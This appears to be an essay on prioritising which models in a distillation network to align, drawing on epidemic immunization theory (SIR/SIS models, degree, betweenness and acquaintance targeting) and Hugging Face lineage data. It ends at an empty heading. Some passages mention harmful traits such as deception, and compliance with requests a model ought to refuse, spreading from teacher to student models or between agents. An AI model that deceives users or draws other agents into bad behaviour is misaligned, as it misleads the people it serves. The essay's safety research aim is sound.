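# Which models in a distillation network to align first

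## Models trained on other models' outputs, and the comparison with vaccination

AI developers increasingly train new models on text that other models wrote, which usually costs less than paying people to write it. As a result, a tendency of one model can turn up in the models that learned from it, and later in their successors.

Some of these tendencies are harmful, such as a tendency to deceive users or to help with requests that the model ought to refuse. Developers can often reduce such a tendency by further training. But finding it and training it away takes skilled people, computing power and access to the model, and nobody has enough of these to treat every model thoroughly. Developers therefore have to decide which models to treat first, given that models learn from one another.

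When vaccine is scarce, health authorities have to make a similar decision about whom to vaccinate first. Epidemiologists have developed rules for this, such as starting with the people who have the most contacts. Whether those rules would also work for choosing models depends on how closely training on another model's outputs resembles catching a disease.

### How one model learns from another

A language model is a large neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts. Pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, produces a base model that has learned patterns from a huge body of text. Developers then fine-tune the base model by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, to suit it to a task or make it more useful in general.

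Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, which takes fewer computing resources. A grid of weights W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA replaces W with W + BA, where B has 4,096 rows and (for example) 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Training changes only A and B, which together hold about 131,000 numbers, less than one per cent of the original grid.

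The examples for fine-tuning can come from people or from another model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines distillation as training a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a more powerful "teacher". Toner (2026) gave much the same definition in testimony to the US Senate. The teacher does not have to be the stronger model, though, and it is more convenient to use the word for any training of one model on another's outputs.

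DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a large and well-documented case of training models on another model's outputs. While building a model that reasons at length before it answers, the Chinese company DeepSeek had an intermediate version (a checkpoint) answer a large collection of problems, mostly in mathematics and programming, several times each. The company kept only correct answers and discarded those whose reasoning mixed languages or was hard to read, which left about 600,000 examples. It added about 200,000 more on writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, using the data and methods of its earlier model DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek then fine-tuned six existing models on the combined set, going through the data two or three times. Four were from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family, with sizes from 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights. The fine-tuned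 models reasoned better than the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same models.

DeepSeek wanted to pass on a skill, but a teacher model may also pass on traits, which matters for alignment. A trait is a lasting disposition of a model, such as a preference, a habit of refusing harmful requests, or a tendency to deceive. DeepSeek filtered its reasoning examples for correctness and readability, but a teacher with almost any trait could in principle write a correct, readable solution. There is evidence that harmful traits do pass from teacher to student. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports such transfer even in a setting where the student wrote all the text and the teacher only scored it. Traits can also pass through training data that has no visible connection to them, an effect called subliminal learning.

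Bengio and colleagues define alignment broadly, as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, and they leave open whose intentions those are. A narrower definition is enough for choosing which models to align first. In this sense, aligning a model means changing it so that it behaves as intended and lacks the harmful trait in question.

Companies distil their own models and other companies' models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), leading labs routinely turn their large models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. In the same announcement, Anthropic accuses three rival labs of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through fraudulent accounts. That accusation comes from a competitor, but the general practice is not in doubt. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train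 homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found distillation in mainstream industrial use. In one project, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with GPT-4o mini to produce 10,750 examples in two languages for training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

Synthetic data is training text written by a model. A model trained on it is a student of whatever model wrote it, even if its developers never thought of the process as distillation. Developers now use synthetic data in pre-training too. The American company Arcee used a mix of 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for its Trinity Large model. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) reports that over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text were generated for that mix, most of it rephrased web pages. *It's All Training*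 (2026) describes models trained on an entirely synthetic corpus, built from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents a family of open models, reports that most of their synthetic pre-training data was not verified. The developers did not compare the mathematical solutions with reference answers or run the code, because strict filtering would have made the data less diverse.

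### Networks, SIR and SIS

Teacher and student models form a distillation network, which can be drawn as a graph, a set of points (nodes) with links between some of them. Each node is a model, and an arrow runs from each teacher to each of its students. A node's degree is its number of links. Because these links have a direction, each node has two degrees. The out-degree is the number of arrows leaving the node, or how many students the model has, and the in-degree is the number of arrows arriving, or how many teachers it has.

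The DeepSeek case shows why a node has to be a particular version of a model. The checkpoint that generated the reasoning examples has an out-degree of at least seven. Its students include six Qwen and Llama models and the released DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek trained on the same 800,000 examples. R1 is therefore a fellow student of the six, not their teacher. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for harmless answers in a final round of training, after the examples had been generated, so the examples could not have passed any improvements from that round to the six. Each of the six also has an in-degree of at least two, because DeepSeek-V3 generated part of the data.

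Epidemiologists represent people as nodes in a network and the contacts that can pass on a disease as links. They then sort the people into compartments by health. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues, 2015) reviews the many models of this kind, most of which build on two simple ones.

In the SIR model, a person is susceptible (S), infected (I) or removed (R). A susceptible person who meets an infected one may catch the disease. An infected person eventually moves to R by recovering with permanent immunity or by dying. Nobody leaves R, so every SIR outbreak eventually ends with no infected people left.

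The SIS model has no third compartment. Infected people become susceptible again as soon as they recover, so they can catch the same disease repeatedly. The infection can therefore persist indefinitely, with new cases balancing recoveries.

Both models run on two rates. Write β for the rate at which an infected person infects others when everyone else is susceptible, and μ for the rate at which infected people recover. If people mix at random, and s and i are the susceptible and infected fractions of the population, then

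di/dt = βsi − μi.

At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, so s is close to 1 and the equation reduces to di/dt = (β − μ)i. The infected fraction grows exponentially if β is larger than μ and shrinks if it is smaller. The ratio of the two is the basic reproduction number, R0 = β/μ. It is the average number of people whom one infected person infects in a population where everyone else is susceptible. (An infection lasts 1/μ on average, which is why dividing by μ turns a rate into a number of cases.)

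An outbreak dies out when R0 is below 1 because each round of infection is smaller than the last. With R0 = 0.8, a hundred cases lead to about 80, then 64, then 51, and the outbreak totals about 500 cases however large the population is. With R0 = 1.5, the same hundred cases lead to 150, then 225, and more than 5,700 by the tenth round, with growth continuing this way until susceptible people start to run short. However, Pastor-Satorras and colleagues point out that an outbreak with R0 above 1 can still die out by luck while the cases are few.

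In the SIS model, R0 also determines the fraction of the population infected at equilibrium. Setting di/dt to zero with s = 1 − i gives i = 1 − 1/R0, so a disease with R0 = 2 keeps half the population infected.

If every person has the same number of contacts k, and β now stands for the infection rate per contact, then R0 = kβ/μ. Vaccination effectively reduces k by removing contacts through which the disease could have passed. If it removes enough of them, each case leads to fewer than one new case on average, and the outbreak stops even if some people are unvaccinated. But real people differ widely in their number of contacts, so it matters who is vaccinated.

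### Models in place of people

*Model Medicine* (2026) has already proposed "model epidemiology", the study of how problems spread across groups of models, but acknowledges that the field is still largely conceptual. In *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, Wang (2026) develops a mathematical version that treats bodies of training data and AI models as two populations that infect each other. Contaminated data degrades the models trained on it, and those models add more synthetic text to the data. Wang calculates an R0 of 2.62 under baseline assumptions, and between 1.10 and 6.63 across three scenarios.

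Those numbers do not carry over to harmful traits, because "infection" in Wang's model means that a corpus or a model has taken in enough synthetic text to lose quality. Wang also presents the values of R0 as illustrations, not measurements. The equations assume that all models mix evenly, and they closely matched a simulation on a dense random network (an R² of about 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match). When a fifth of the models in the simulation carried ten times the usual traffic, R² fell to 0.29. If a few models do most of the teaching, equations that treat all models alike will therefore describe the spread badly. Even when they fit well, they cannot be used to choose which model to treat first, because that requires the graph of the network.

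Put term by term, the comparison looks like this:

| In an epidemic | In a distillation network |
|---|---|
| Person | Model, in one particular version |
| Contact | Training on another model's outputs |
| Infection | Acquiring a harmful trait |
| Infectious period | The time during which developers train students on the model's outputs |
| R0 | The average number of students that acquire the trait from one teacher that has it, when no other model has it yet |
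| Vaccine | Alignment |
| Immune person | Aligned model |

The correspondence between vaccine and alignment is looser than the others. People normally get a vaccine before they are exposed to the disease, whereas developers often align a model that already has the trait, so alignment has to serve as both cure and vaccine. It is also unclear which epidemic model applies. If an aligned model keeps its good behaviour through all later training, it belongs in the R compartment of SIR. If further training on a bad teacher's outputs can bring the trait back, SIS is closer. Wang prefers a compromise in which immunity wears off.

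"Contact" here means only training on another model's outputs. Models can also influence one another in conversation, for example when several work on a task as agents and one draws the others into bad behaviour. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) studies that kind of spread and distinguishes it from transfer between teacher and student. Conversation doesn't change a model's weights, and its influence lasts only while the text carrying it remains in the model's context. This kind of spread needs different remedies and doesn't bear on which models in a distillation network to align first, unless somebody later trains a model on the transcripts, which is distillation.

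For the vaccination rules to carry over to models, five assumptions have to hold, at least roughly:

- Whoever chooses the targets knows the links. Nobody can start with the best-connected people without counting contacts, and for models this means knowing who trained what on whose outputs.
- One contact can infect. In SIR and SIS a single infected neighbour is enough, with some probability, and each further infected neighbour adds another independent chance. A student would have to be able to acquire a trait from one bad teacher, whatever its other teachers are like.
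- Immunity is complete. A vaccinated person in these models cannot catch the disease at all. An aligned model would have to stay free of the trait whatever data its developers train it on afterwards.
- The immune transmit nothing. This is what allows epidemiologists to treat vaccination as deleting a node from the graph, along with all its links. The outputs of an aligned model would have to carry none of the trait to its students.
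- The network does not react. The other people keep the contacts they had before the vaccination campaign. Developers would likewise have to go on using the same teachers after some of those teachers have changed.

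## How immunization research chooses targets in a contact network

Researchers who study whom to vaccinate usually make all five of these assumptions. They also assume that an infection can travel along a link in either direction, which is true of most human contacts but not of training one model on another's outputs. These assumptions let them calculate how many people a health authority has to vaccinate, which depends heavily on how the authority chooses them and on how much the number of contacts varies from person to person.

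### Random immunization

An authority that knows nothing about contacts can only vaccinate at random. Whether that stops a disease depends on how far the disease's spreading rate is above the epidemic threshold, below which the disease dies out without vaccination. Network researchers define the spreading rate as β/μ and often write it λ. If everyone has k contacts, R0 equals kβ/μ, so the threshold is 1/k.

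Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Immunization of complex networks*, derived the threshold of the SIS model for networks in which degrees differ. Write P(k) for the fraction of nodes that have k links, iₖ for the infected fraction of those nodes, and Θ for the probability that a randomly chosen link leads to an infected node. If the unit of time is the average length of an infection, then

diₖ/dt = λk(1 − iₖ)Θ − iₖ.

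The first term counts new infections: a susceptible node with k links has k chances of catching the disease from a neighbour. The second term counts recoveries. At equilibrium the two are equal, which gives

iₖ = λkΘ / (1 + λkΘ).

Nodes with many links are therefore more likely to carry the infection. They also sit at the end of more links. A node with 50 links is ten times as likely as a node with 5 to be at the end of a link picked at random, so the probability that a link leads to a node of degree k is kP(k)/⟨k⟩, where ⟨k⟩ is the mean degree. Averaging iₖ with these weights has to give Θ again:

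Θ = (1/⟨k⟩) Σ kP(k) · λkΘ / (1 + λkΘ).

Θ = 0, meaning no infection anywhere, always solves this equation. As Θ increases from zero, the right-hand side rises more and more slowly and never reaches 1. A second solution, with the infection present, therefore exists only if the right-hand side starts out steeper than Θ itself. Its slope at Θ = 0 is λ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩, where ⟨k²⟩ is the mean of the squared degrees. Setting the slope equal to 1 gives the epidemic threshold:

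λc = ⟨k⟩ / ⟨k²⟩.

When all nodes have the same degree, this is 1/k again. When degrees differ, squaring them gives great weight to the few nodes with very many links, usually called hubs. Suppose that 990 people have 4 contacts each and 10 have 104 each. The mean degree is 5, but the mean squared degree is 124, so λc is about 0.04. If all 1,000 people had 5 contacts, λc would be 0.2, so the ten hubs make the threshold for a disease to persist about five times lower.

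Random vaccination works by wasting some of the disease's opportunities. If a fraction g of the nodes is immune, the same fraction of contacts leads nowhere, and the spreading rate effectively falls to λ(1 − g). The disease dies out once this is below λc. The immunization threshold, the fraction of nodes that must be immune for that to happen, is therefore

gc = 1 − λc/λ = 1 − (1/λ) · ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩.

At a spreading rate of 0.25, the authority would have to vaccinate 20 per cent of the population in which everyone has 5 contacts, and 84 per cent of the population with ten hubs.

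Degrees are even more unequal in scale-free networks, where they follow a power law: the fraction of nodes with k links is roughly proportional to k^(−γ), often with γ between 2 and 3. As such a network grows, its mean degree levels off but its mean squared degree keeps increasing, because larger networks contain larger hubs, and the fraction of nodes with a given degree falls too slowly as degree rises to offset the squaring. λc therefore tends to 0 and gc tends to 1. In the limit of an infinitely large network, random vaccination fails unless it reaches everybody, however slowly the disease spreads.

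Real networks are finite, so the immunization threshold stays below 1 and can approach it slowly as the network grows. In the Barabási–Albert model, a standard way to generate scale-free networks with γ = 3, nodes join one at a time, and each attaches m links preferentially to nodes that already have many. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's approximations for N nodes give a λc of about 2/(m ln N). With m = 3 and a spreading rate of 0.25, the immunization threshold is about 71 per cent for 10,000 nodes and 81 per cent for a million.

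The problem is worse for smaller γ. *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, a later chapter by the same two physicists, calculates thresholds for networks whose degrees have an upper limit. With γ near 2.5 and a limit somewhere between 100 and 1,000 links, the epidemic threshold is still only about a tenth of the threshold for a homogeneous network (one whose nodes all have nearly the same degree) with the same mean degree.

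Eliminating an infection is also harder than making it rare. For a very large Barabási–Albert network, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani estimate that immunizing most nodes at random leaves a fraction 2·exp(−1/(mλ(1 − g))) infected. With m = 3, λ = 0.25 and 80 per cent of nodes immune (g = 0.8), the infection never disappears, but only about one node in 400 has it at any one time.

Computer viruses of the 1990s seem to have behaved this way. Antivirus software usually came out within days or weeks of the first report of a virus. Yet in the records from 1996 to 2000 that the chapter discusses, viruses in program files typically lasted six to nine months, and two other kinds lasted about 14 months. Surviving viruses typically infected no more than one computer in a thousand. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani attribute this pattern to users installing and updating their software more or less haphazardly,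 which amounts to random immunization of a scale-free network. They inferred this from how long the viruses lasted, not from records of which computers had protection.

### The best connected first

If the authority knows everyone's degree, it can vaccinate people in order of degree, starting with the best-connected. This protects the people most likely to catch the disease and to pass it on. It also leaves everyone else with fewer contacts who could infect them.

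In the population of 1,000, vaccinating the ten hubs removes about a fifth of the other people's contacts. The epidemic threshold rises from 0.04 to about 0.30, according to Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's formula for the remaining network. A disease with a spreading rate of 0.25 now dies out. Vaccinating people at random would take about 840 vaccinations to achieve this.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani tested the rule by simulating SIS epidemics at a spreading rate of 0.25 on networks with 10,000 to a million nodes and a mean degree of 6. They used fully rewired Watts–Strogatz networks, in which degrees vary little, and Barabási–Albert networks with m = 3. They started each run with half of the susceptible nodes infected and recorded the infection level once it had settled, averaging over at least 100 starting configurations and ten networks.

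| Network | Random immunization | Best connected first |
|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous (Watts–Strogatz) | Threshold near 0.385 | About the same as random |
| Scale-free (Barabási–Albert) | No threshold found | Threshold near 0.16 |

For random immunization of the homogeneous network, the theory predicts that eradicating the infection requires immunizing a fraction of about 0.36 of the nodes, close to the simulated value. Targeting brought no advantage there because the best-connected nodes had only slightly more links than the rest. In the scale-free network, targeting eradicated the infection by immunizing about a sixth of the nodes, whereas random immunization never eradicated it.

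The theory is less accurate for targeted immunization. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani derive an approximate immunization threshold of exp(−2/(mλ)) for the Barabási–Albert network. For m = 3 and λ = 0.25 this is about 0.07, less than half the simulated value. Restoring a term that the approximation drops raises the result only to about 0.08. The simulated value is also an estimate, extrapolated linearly from the highest immunization levels at which the infection survived. The formula is more useful for seeing how the threshold changes with the spreading rate than for deciding how many nodes to treat.

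Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani also consider a graded rule, which vaccinates a larger share of people in groups with more contacts. Among people with k contacts, the share is 1 − 1/(λk) wherever k is above 1/λ, which leaves every group with the same effective exposure to the disease. The total share of a Barabási–Albert network that must be vaccinated is then (mλ)²/3, or about 0.19 in the same case. This is well above the 0.07 their formula gives for strict targeting, but still a small part of the network.

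They also simulated epidemics on a real map of part of the Internet, with 6,313 nodes and 12,362 links. Immunizing a random quarter of the nodes cut the level of infection by less than half. When they started with the best-connected nodes, immunizing a very small fraction was enough to stop the infection from persisting.

### Nodes on the most paths

A node can matter for spread without having many links. For example, suppose a population consists of two groups of five people and an eleventh person, Ana. Everyone in a group is in contact with everyone else in it, Ana is in contact with two members of each group, and there are no other contacts. Ana has four contacts, as do the six people who never meet her. The four people who do meet her have five each, so the degree rule would pick one of them. Vaccinating that person would still let infection pass between the groups through Ana, whereas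 vaccinating Ana would separate the groups.

Betweenness measures this kind of importance. A node's betweenness is the sum, over every pair of other nodes, of the fraction of shortest paths between them that pass through that node. All 25 pairs with one person in each group connect through Ana, so her betweenness is 25. Each of her four contacts has a betweenness of 9, because the shortest paths from the rest of their group to Ana and the other group are split equally between two contacts. The remaining six people have a betweenness of zero.

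Holme, Kim and colleagues, in *Attack vulnerability of complex networks*, compared degree and betweenness as ways to choose which nodes to remove to break up a network. They removed nodes one by one and measured the size of the largest connected group and the length of the remaining paths. Removing a node has the same effect on spread as making it completely immune, so the most damaging order of removal is also a good order for vaccination.

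They ran each attack in two ways, either ranking all the nodes once at the start or recalculating the ranks after every removal. The two removal orders can differ a great deal, because removing one bridge may leave another as the only route between two groups, or cut off a region so completely that its other bridges no longer matter.

Which attack did most damage depended on the network:

| Network | Most damaging attack |
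|---|---|
| 2,010 physicists linked by joint papers | Betweenness |
| 2,210 Internet networks linked by traffic | Degree and betweenness about equal |
| Random graph | Recalculated degree |
| Small-world network, with mostly local links and a few shortcuts | Recalculated betweenness |
| Barabási–Albert scale-free network | Little difference at first, later recalculated betweenness |

Degree and betweenness are usually correlated, because a node with many links tends to lie on many paths. The correlation was stronger among the best-connected nodes of the Internet map than among those of the physicists' network, which helps to explain why the choice between them mattered less on the Internet map. In the small-world network, nearly all nodes had similar degrees, so degree was a poor guide to which nodes to remove. When about a quarter of its nodes had been removed, the recalculated degree attack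 was the least damaging of the four. In a sixth network, which was scale-free but had more links between a node's neighbours, recalculating degree did not always help.

Later work on recalculation is mostly consistent with the findings of Holme and colleagues. *Scaling of percolation transitions on Erdös-Rényi networks under centrality-based attacks* (2019) describes recalculated attacks as generally more efficient, and cites reports that betweenness is the most efficient measure for choosing targets in many artificial and real networks. However, betweenness is not always worth the extra effort, as the results for the random graph and the Internet map show.

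Salathé and Jones (2010), in *Dynamics and Control of Diseases in Networks with Community Structure*, studied how disease spreads on measured and simulated contact networks. In networks with strong community structure, immunizing people who bridged communities worked better than immunizing those with the most contacts.

An authority can find a person's degree by asking that person, but it needs a map of the whole network to find their betweenness, because a link between two strangers far away can change which paths are shortest.

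### Acquaintance immunization

Often nobody has such a map, or even a list of how many contacts each person has. It is still possible to find well-connected people because, on average, your friends have more friends than you do. The sociologist Scott Feld described this pattern in 1991, and it later became known as the friendship paradox. *Friendship paradoxes in networks* (Lee and Jo, 2026) reviews the research that followed.

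The reason is that a person with many friends appears on many other people's lists of friends. Follow a random link, and the node at its end has a mean degree of

⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ = ⟨k⟩ + σ²/⟨k⟩,

where σ² is the variance of the degrees. This is larger than the mean degree unless all nodes have the same degree. In the population with ten hubs, a random person has 5 contacts on average, while the person at the end of a random link has nearly 25.

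Picking a random person and then one of that person's friends is slightly different from following a random link, but the friend also has at least the mean number of links on average. When the average degree of each node's neighbours is summed over all nodes, a link between nodes of degrees a and b contributes a/b + b/a, which is at least 2 and equals 2 only if a = b. The total is therefore at least twice the number of links, which is also the sum of all the degrees.

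The ratio ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ is the reciprocal of the epidemic threshold λc because infections travel along links and so reach well-connected people disproportionately often. The uneven distribution of links makes random vaccination ineffective, but it also provides a way to find these well-connected people.

Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham, in *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations*, turned this into a rule called acquaintance immunization, which is to pick a person at random, ask that person to name a random contact, and vaccinate the contact. In the population with ten hubs, about one nomination in five names a hub. Fifty nominations would find six or seven of the ten hubs on average, whereas vaccinating fifty people at random would have about a 40 per cent chance of reaching at least one.

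To find how many nominations are enough, Cohen and colleagues traced an infection through the network from neighbour to neighbour. They assumed that it passes along every link to a node that is not immune, and that the degrees of neighbouring nodes are unrelated.

1. Suppose that there are N nodes and the authority makes Np random picks, where p may exceed 1 because it can pick a node more than once. On any one pick, a particular node with k links comes up with probability 1/N and then names a particular neighbour with probability 1/k. The chance that it never names that neighbour is (1 − 1/(Nk))^(Np), which is close to e^(−p/k).

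2. Average this chance over the degrees of nodes at the ends of random links, and call the result ν. A node with k links escapes immunization only if none of its k neighbours names it, which has probability ν^k. Hubs seldom escape, because each has so many neighbours who might name it.

3. Now follow the infection along a link. The link leads to a node of degree k with probability kP(k)/⟨k⟩, and from there k − 1 other links lead onward. For the infection to get through, none of the node's k − 2 other neighbours may have named it, which has probability ν^(k−2). It must also have named neither the neighbour that the infection came from nor the one it goes to next, which has probability e^(−2p/k).

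4. Multiply these factors and add up over all degrees. The result is the number by which the infection grows from one layer of neighbours to the next. The outbreak stops if it is below 1, so the critical value of p satisfies

Σ [P(k)k(k − 1)/⟨k⟩] · ν^(k−2) · e^(−2p/k) = 1.

This gives the number of nominations. Different people name the same hubs, so the fraction of nodes that end up immune is smaller and equals 1 − Σ P(k)ν^k.

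In scale-free networks with γ between 2 and 3, the immunization threshold falls from about 1 under random vaccination to about 0.25 under the acquaintance rule. Simulations with a million nodes agreed with the calculation. But the authority must ask many people. For γ = 2.5, the critical p is about 0.81, or about 81 picks per 100 people. Asking each person for more than one contact reduces this to about 40 picks.

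This 0.25 is not directly comparable with the 0.16 for degree targeting, so the gap of nine percentage points does not show how many vaccinations knowing the degrees saves. Cohen and colleagues calculated their figure for a disease that passes along every available link, while Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated one that often fails to spread. For an SIR disease that crosses a link with probability q, the sum in the last step only has to fall to 1/q, so fewer vaccinations are enough.

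Cohen and colleagues expected acquaintance immunization to be harder to manipulate than a rule that relies on people's reports of their own contacts. They also proposed a stricter version, in which the authority vaccinates only people whom several others have named. This lowers the threshold further but requires asking more questions.

A little more information helps a good deal. *Improving immunization strategies* (2007) proposes asking each randomly chosen person for a contact who has more links than they do. In three real social networks and a model scale-free network, this worked nearly as well as immunizing the best connected people first, without needing a map of the network. *Efficient network immunization under limited knowledge* (Liu, Sanhedrai and colleagues, 2020) analyses a strategy of repeatedly looking at n random people and vaccinating the best connected of them. With n = 1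 this is random vaccination, and when n covers the whole population it is the same as vaccinating the best connected first. In random graphs, n of about 10 did nearly as well as knowing every degree. In scale-free networks with γ between 2 and 3, n has to grow with the logarithm of the network's size, which is small even for a million nodes.

### When part of the network is hidden

Rosenblatt, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Immunization Strategies in Networks with Missing Data*, examined how much of a network can be missing before degree and betweenness stop being the best guides to whom to immunize. For each setting, they generated 5,000 networks of 1,000 nodes that resembled a network of people at high risk of HIV in Colorado Springs. They hid a random share of each network's nodes, used the incomplete network to choose whom to immunize, and then simulated 2,000 SIR outbreaks on the complete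 one.

Without immunization, the average outbreak in their main setting reached 58 per cent of the population. The degree rule reduced this greatly but lost much of its advantage as more nodes went missing:

| Share of population immunized | Average outbreak, nothing hidden | Average outbreak, 80% of nodes hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | About 17% | 26% |
| 10% | 4% | 24% |

When most of the network was hidden, doubling the number of vaccinations achieved very little. The degree rule cannot select a hub that is missing from the map or count links to missing nodes. Even so, every targeting rule did better than random immunization at every level of missing data.

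Rosenblatt and colleagues found that degree and betweenness remained the best guides until between 50 and 80 per cent of the nodes were missing, depending on how many people they immunized. (The range was 40 to 80 per cent in networks with more or fewer closed triangles of contacts.) Beyond that point, acquaintance rules worked better, but only if people could name contacts outside the observed part of the network, because the rules' advantage comes from the chance to discover hidden nodes.

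One version also added newly discovered contacts to the list of people to ask. In the main setting, it became slightly more effective as the hidden share grew, because people tended to name well-connected contacts, who then named others. The effect was weaker or absent in some other networks.

Targeting also helped more in networks with hubs. With 10 per cent immunized and 40 per cent of nodes missing, the degree rule cut the outbreak by 14 percentage points more than random immunization in the Colorado Springs networks. The difference was 5 points in networks modelled on friendships in an American school, where degrees are more even.

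The nodes in this study went missing at random. If instead the best-connected people are the most likely to avoid a survey, the degree rule could fail sooner than these figures suggest. Rosenblatt and colleagues name missing central nodes as a problem for future work.

A map can also be incomplete because the observation period was short. *Immunization strategies for epidemic processes in time-varying contact networks* (2013) reports that the people with the most contacts over the full dataset already ranked among the best connected early on, although their exact order kept changing. A short record of contacts may therefore be enough to pick a good group of targets.

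### Tests on measured contacts

Most of the evidence so far comes from artificial networks, but Lee and Jo also review tests that used records of real contacts. In one, Christakis and Fowler tracked a 2009 flu outbreak at Harvard, comparing 319 students in a control group with 425 students whom members of that group had named as friends. The flu spread among the friends about two weeks earlier. This confirms that nominations can be used to find people whom a real disease reaches early, although the study did not use them to choose whom to vaccinate.

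Tests of vaccination itself are simulations on measured or partly measured networks. Manzo and van de Rijt used the numbers of close contacts reported by 2,029 people in a French survey. With ten vaccinations a day and few closed triangles in the network, peak infections fell from 437 people without vaccination to 174 with random vaccination, 62 with the acquaintance rule, and 16 when the best connected were vaccinated first. Nominations therefore achieved most of the reduction that full knowledge of people's contact numbers did.

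The acquaintance rule, which vaccinates people whom others have named, achieved much less in 75 Indian villages for which Yang and colleagues had the full networks. Random vaccination reduced total cases by 32.3 per cent, and the acquaintance rule reduced them by only a further 10.7 per cent. Choosing people by degree or betweenness from the full network cut cases by about two-thirds compared with random vaccination. The acquaintance rule seems to beat random vaccination reliably, but how close it comes to targeting from the full network varies widely.

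Part of the variation may come from what people count as a contact, because a nomination is most useful when it follows the links that carry the infection. Coviello and colleagues built two networks of the same roughly 169,000 users of the review site Yelp. One recorded friendships, and the other linked people who had reviewed the same business on the same day, as a stand-in for meeting in person. They simulated a disease that spread through these meetings. Vaccinating friends of random users worked better than vaccinating the random users themselves, and vaccinating people whom random users would later meet worked best.

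If the authority can identify infected people, it can ask who infected them. Kojaku and colleagues found that this backward tracing favours well-connected people even more strongly than the acquaintance rule does, because a person with many contacts is more likely both to catch the disease and to pass it on. In a simulation using contacts recorded among 567 people in Copenhagen, backward tracing cut the epidemic peak by about half, compared with about 15 per cent for the control group.

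Nominations worked less well in a simulation of behaviour rather than disease. McMillan and Schaefer modelled drinking among 4,819 American high school students, using data on their reported friendships and drinking. An intervention lowered drinking more when it targeted students with high betweenness, or students whom many others named as friends, than when it targeted students at random. When randomly chosen students brought their friends along, the intervention did not lower drinking significantly more than random targeting did. Students in the model could change their friends as well as their drinking, whereas the standard vaccination rules assume that contacts stay fixed.

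## Which models learn from which, and how much of it can be seen

A health authority can ask people whom they meet, but anyone who wants to apply the same targeting rules to models has to work out which models learned from which, using what developers publish or traces of a teacher model in its students' text.

### Three kinds of link

Developers can link two models by distillation, or by starting from one model's weights and training them further. A third kind of link usually arises by accident, when people post model-written text online and developers later collect it with other web text for training.

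Links between models are best recorded when one model is built from another's weights. Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, lets uploaders name the model they started from. Distillation has no such register, and developers describe it in technical reports, dataset descriptions or training code, if at all. Shared web text leaves almost no record, because a web page rarely names the model that wrote it. It also connects models through a common pool of text rather than in pairs, so modelling its effects requires different equations.

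A model can be linked to other models in several ways. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of DeepSeek's six distilled models, got its weights from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its training text from DeepSeek's models, so it could have picked up traits from either source.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped which models were built from the weights of others. They collected the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and linked each model to any parent its uploader had named. A child could be a fine-tuned version of its parent, an adapter (a small trained addition, as in LoRA), a quantized copy (with weights stored less precisely to save memory) or a merger of several models. Without the mergers, each model has at most one parent, so the families form trees.

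IBM's Granite 3.1 has a fairly small tree of 147 models over five generations. The original model has 18 children, but only two of them have children of their own.

Family sizes are extremely unequal. Laufer and colleagues count 191,072 fine-tuning links, or about one for every ten models. They also count nearly 120 million pairs of siblings, meaning two models that developers fine-tuned from the same parent. A parent with n children contributes n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so such a high total requires some enormous families. Together, the two counts give the average number of fine-tuned children that a parent has when one finds it by following a random link backwards:

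(2 × 119,795,843 + 191,072) / 191,072 ≈ 1,255.

The average model has about 0.1 fine-tuned children, while the parent in a randomly chosen link has more than a thousand on average. The second figure is the ratio ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ from the friendship paradox, calculated for out-degrees alone.

Most of the trees are also shallow. There are 40,922 grandparent-grandchild pairs, so only about a fifth of the fine-tuned models come from a model that is itself a recorded fine-tune. A few chains, though, reach nearly 40 generations.

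To see what children inherit, Laufer and colleagues compared the labels attached to each model, such as its licence, task and languages. Models in the same tree had more similar labels than random pairs did. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, so children tend to change in the same direction. If each child changed randomly and independently, two siblings would differ more from each other than from the parent.

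The licence changed in 15 per cent of parent-child pairs and the task in 23 per cent. Licences generally moved from restrictive commercial terms to permissive ones, sometimes contrary to the parent's licence. Lists of supported languages tended to shrink towards English alone, and a child's documentation was on average about half as long as its parent's.

These labels are weak evidence about traits such as deception. Uploaders or their software fill them in, and about 30 per cent of the derived models have documentation whose wording marks it as automatically generated. Sibling models could therefore have similar labels because their developers used the same software, even if the models behave differently.

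The trees also represent a distillation network only partially, because they record inherited weights. They would show DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as a child of Qwen2.5-Math-7B but omit the model that generated its training data. Even the record of weights is incomplete, because it depends on uploaders naming the parent model.

### Which models write the training data

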